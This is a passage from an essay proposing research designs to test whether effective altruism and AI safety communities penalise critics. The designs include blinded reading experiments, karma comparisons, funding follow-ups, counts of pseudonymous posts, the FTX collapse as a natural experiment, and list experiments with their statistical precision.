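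The researchers could also vary the conclusion, so that correcting the same arithmetic error raises the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe in one version and lowers it in another. Since the reasoning would be equally good in both versions, a gap between their ratings would suggest that readers were judging the conclusion.

A study with about 175 readers per version would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations in the ratings. That number is realistic for a community of this size, and fewer readers would be needed if each rated several texts. If the ratings hardly differed in a study this large, that would be evidence against the idea that readers penalise heterodox writers.

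The main confounder is that an author's name can be useful evidence. A reader who trusts an experienced forecaster's judgement over a stranger's isn't suppressing the stranger. The texts should therefore contain only claims that readers can check for themselves. Style is a similar confounder if one version is really harder to follow, so a separate group should first confirm that all the versions are equally clear.

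*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) describes a comparable trial of whether peer reviewers stick too closely to their first impressions. Of the 108 researchers who reviewed a paper, some first saw a flawed version that was later corrected, while others saw only the correct one. The experimenters hid the trial's purpose from the reviewers and checked that the flaw had affected how good the paper seemed. An EA version would need a similar check, because finding no bias would mean little if readers hadn't noticed the author's name.

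Researchers could also use real posts. An alternative website for reading the EA Forum already has a button that hides authors' names, so researchers could ask a random half of a group of volunteers to use it and compare how the two halves vote.

The closest thing to such an experiment in these communities began on LessWrong in February 2012. In *LW anchoring experiment*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern tested whether the first comment under a post affected its karma. After publishing a post, Gwern or one of several other writers flipped a coin to decide whether to leave generic praise that began "Upvoted" or generic criticism that began "Downvoted", using a second account. They did this for 17 posts.

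The posts with praise averaged 44 karma and those with criticism about 21, but one very popular post accounted for much of the gap, and chance could easily explain the rest. The comments' own scores differed more clearly, with the empty criticism averaging about −6 and the empty praise staying close to zero. Gwern had expected readers to treat the two alike. The difference in comment scores is some evidence that LessWrong's readers at that time punished bad criticism more than bad praise. But the comments criticised individual posts, not the community's beliefs, so the result is not evidence of how readers would have treated a good heterodox argument.

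### Comparing votes on posts of similar quality

Votes on real posts show how readers behave outside an experiment, but researchers need a separate measure of quality to interpret them. One group of raters could grade the quality of posts without seeing names or scores, while another group marked which posts were heterodox. If heterodox posts earned about as much karma as orthodox posts matched for quality, subject and author reputation, that would count against suppression by voters.

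Some of the data already exist. Brooks, a fellow of the Future of Life Foundation, collected every post and comment on the EA Forum from 2024 and 2025, had AI models grade them for "epistemic quality", and offered to share the data and code. One reader suspected that the grades instead measured tone and complexity, which karma may reward too. If so, the grades could hide a karma penalty for blunt criticism, because bluntness would also lower a critic's grade and make the low karma look deserved.

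Noisy ratings cause the opposite error. Suppose heterodox posts are worse by one point of quality on average, each point adds 20 karma, and voters have no bias. If half the variation in the ratings is noise, heterodox posts will be half a point worse on average than orthodox posts with the same rating. They will therefore get 10 karma less, and it will look as though voters penalised them for their conclusions. Averaging four independent raters would reduce this false penalty to about 4 karma.

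Early votes also add noise. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly voted on thousands of comments on a social news site. In the abstract that Gwern quotes, they report that an early upvote raised final ratings by 25 percent on average, while other users tended to correct an early downvote. This is mildly reassuring for critics who worry about early downvotes, although users can't correct the score of a post they never see.

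A LessWrong user once proposed a similar experiment, in which a bot would change the scores of random posts by one point and undo the change five days later. Another user said they would support banning the person for it. Researchers would need the site's permission to manipulate votes but can study past votes without it. They should save posts as they appear, though, since authors sometimes delete unpopular criticism. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* describes this happening to a comment that warned about Bankman-Fried.

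### Following critics' grants

Researchers could match each person who published a deep critique with someone in the same field who had similar experience, the same funder and a similar grant record, but had not published one. They could then compare the share of each group whose funding was renewed in the two years after the critique. Similar renewal rates would be evidence against retaliation by funders.

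Public databases list the grants that funders made but not the applications they rejected, so this study would need the funders' cooperation. The community may also have too few critics for a precise result. If about 70 percent of people normally get a renewal, a comparison of 50 critics with 50 matched colleagues has a 95 percent margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so it could detect a very large drop in the critics' renewal rate but not a modest one.

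Critics may also lose funding for their conduct rather than their criticism. Levin, a Forum user, thinks EA institutions retaliate about as much as other white-collar employers do, but the cases Levin knew about involved power struggles or material support for a disfavoured institution, not Forum posts. Researchers would have to record such conduct for both critics and non-critics.

If only critics with secure jobs dare to publish, a finding that they faced no penalty wouldn't show that people with less secure jobs would be safe. An experiment could partly avoid this problem. SFF and Lightcone Commons already use panels of evaluators, so half of each panel could read applications with the applicant's name and public statements removed. In such a small field, though, many evaluators would recognise the project anyway.

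No published study appears to have made either comparison for EA or AI safety.

### Counting pseudonyms

People who fear retaliation have a reason to hide their names. In *the number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a Forum user argued that burner accounts (anonymous throwaway accounts) are a sign that "we're failing at something", but did not count them. The posts are public, so counting the accounts would be easy.

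The count would mean little without a comparison, because many people on these sites use pseudonyms out of habit, and controversy of any kind may make people more cautious. A better measure would compare the share of pseudonymous posts among those criticising funders or employers with the share among equally heated posts about people who have no power over the writers, such as hostile journalists. If the shares were 40 and 15 percent respectively, fear of powerful people would be a plausible explanation. Equal shares would count against it.

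Researchers shouldn't rely much on the reasons that anonymous critics give. Levin pointed out that it may sound cowardly to hide your name because you don't want people to look at you funny, while fear of professional retaliation gets sympathy. People with either motive will therefore tend to say they fear retaliation.

Researchers have studied anonymous academics in much more detail. They recovered the IP addresses behind about two-thirds of roughly 7 million posts on a message board for economists, and found that the posts came from people at all levels of the profession, including some at elite institutions. So anonymous complaints don't necessarily come from people without power. Tracing posts on the EA Forum in the same way would expose the critics whose fears such a study was meant to measure.

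### Finding people who left

A survey of current members can't show how many people left because they felt unable to speak. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 current members hold back their opinions, and 40 percent of 500 former members did so before they left. The rate across both groups is 300 out of 1,500, or 20 percent, which is twice what a survey of current members would find.

Rethink Priorities is well placed to study this because some people who took earlier EA Surveys agreed to be contacted again. It could check whether respondents who doubted the community's main beliefs were more likely to leave than others. If they were, that would be evidence of sorting. It could then ask the doubters whether anything specific had happened, such as a lost grant or a warning from a manager, because specific events are easier to verify than a general memory of feeling unwelcome.

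The main confounder is that people who left angry may be more likely to reply than people who drifted away. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing how people who replied and people who didn't had answered earlier surveys. If people who left held much the same opinions as those who stayed, and few could name any harm from speaking up, that would count against both suppression and sorting.

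### FTX's collapse as a natural experiment

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one group's situation but not another's. It suddenly removed one of EA's largest funders, for reasons unrelated to what its grantees had said. If fear of losing that money had kept grantees quiet, they should have become more critical afterwards than similar people who had never received any.

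Researchers should count objections to things Bankman-Fried's fund supported, such as longtermism. Criticism of Bankman-Fried himself would not help, since almost everyone criticised him once the fraud was public. Suppose the objections rose from 10 to 16 percent of posts by former grantees, and from 10 to 14 percent of posts by the comparison group. The estimated effect of losing FTX's money would be (16 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 2 percentage points. A precise estimate close to zero would count against the idea that dependence on FTX had silenced people.

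Comparing the number of critical posts before and after FTX's collapse would be misleading because so much else changed. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* reports that use of the Forum levelled off or declined after growing rapidly, and that the EA Newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. According to *EA EDA looking at forum trends across 2023*, comments fell quickly after FTX and other controversies, and AI safety became the most frequent topic from March 2023. If, for example, critical posts fell from 50 out of 500 to 40 out of 320, their number would fall by a fifth, but their share would rise from 10 to 12.5 percent.

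FTX's collapse left many former grantees more dependent on Open Philanthropy, so they may have stopped worrying about one funder only to worry more about the other. Researchers would therefore have to count criticism of each funder's favourite projects separately.

Publication dates can also be misleading. ConcernedEAs wrote most of *Doing EA Better* before FTX collapsed but published it two months afterwards. They may have waited until it felt safer or just needed the time to finish.

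There is little earlier survey evidence to compare with. The *FTX community response survey results*, from December 2022, cover trust in EA organisations and leaders and how satisfied people remembered being before the crisis. Remembered satisfaction is a poor substitute for a measure of fear taken at the time.

Good Ventures' withdrawal from some funding areas in 2024 might provide a cleaner test. Researchers on wild animal welfare lost a major funder while those working on AI safety mostly kept theirs, and there was no fraud to confound the comparison. But people who lost their grants also have a new reason to be angry, so the study would have to exclude complaints about the withdrawal itself.

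### The list experiment

Someone afraid to criticise a funder may also be afraid to admit it in response to a direct survey question about self-censorship. In a list experiment, respondents don't have to answer the sensitive question separately.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) illustrates the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans about the 2007 election. One randomly chosen group heard a list of four ordinary campaign experiences, such as meeting a politician, and said how many had happened to them, but not which ones. A second group heard the same four plus "You received money from a party or politician." For a third group, the fifth item was voting for someone because of such money. The difference between the first group's average count and another group's is an estimate of the share of people the extra item applies to. The list and a direct question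 gave similar estimates for receiving money, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate for voting for someone because of it.

An EA version might use four harmless statements, such as "I have attended an EA conference" and "I donated to an animal charity last year". Half the respondents would also see "In the past year I kept a criticism of an EA funder, employer or leader to myself because I feared the consequences." If the average count were 1.9 without this statement and 2.2 with it, that would mean about 30 percent of members had withheld such a criticism, without identifying any of them.

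The price of this protection is precision. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

If the estimate were that 30 percent of members are holding back, the true share could be anywhere from about 18 to 42 percent. Even if the estimate were zero, about one member in eight could be holding back.

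A study of that size would need 1,000 people, more than half of the roughly 1,800 who answered the satisfaction question in the 2024 EA Survey. Even if all 1,800 took part, the margin of error would be about 9 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take more than 6,000 people. The method would be too imprecise to be useful for alignment researchers, since the 125 whom AE Studio recruited would give a margin of about 35 points.

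Blair and colleagues found that a list experiment's estimate typically has about 14 times the variance of a direct question's, so it needs 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting bias in direct answers only if that bias exceeds 16 percentage points. In the 264 list experiments they analysed, the bias was typically below 10 points, though people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14. An EA list experiment would therefore probably fail to show that members were hiding their views, even if some were.

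Researchers can make the estimate somewhat more precise in two ways. They can run a double list experiment, in which everyone sees two lists and the sensitive statement appears in one of them. This roughly halves the variance, so the margin of error for 1,000 people falls from 12 points to about 9. They can also give the list only to people who don't openly admit to holding back, which reduced the variance by 12 to 50 percent in earlier studies.

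They also have to choose the harmless statements carefully. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) points out that anyone who says every statement applies to them reveals that the sensitive one does. Including a harmless statement that is true of very few members makes this unlikely.

The main confounder is that some members may hide their fear while others exaggerate it because it makes them look brave or wronged. If 10 percent did each, the direct question and the list experiment would give the same estimate, and researchers could wrongly conclude that everyone had answered honestly.

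The main EA surveys have asked direct questions instead, and for a community this small that may be the better choice. According to Blair and colleagues, direct answers are biased only if respondents believe that someone they care about could learn what they said, prefers a particular answer and could punish them for giving another. An effective altruist might well believe this about a survey by Rethink Priorities, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy and employs people she may know. She would have less reason to believe it about a survey by a university with no ties to the movement, especially if it didn't ask for her job title.
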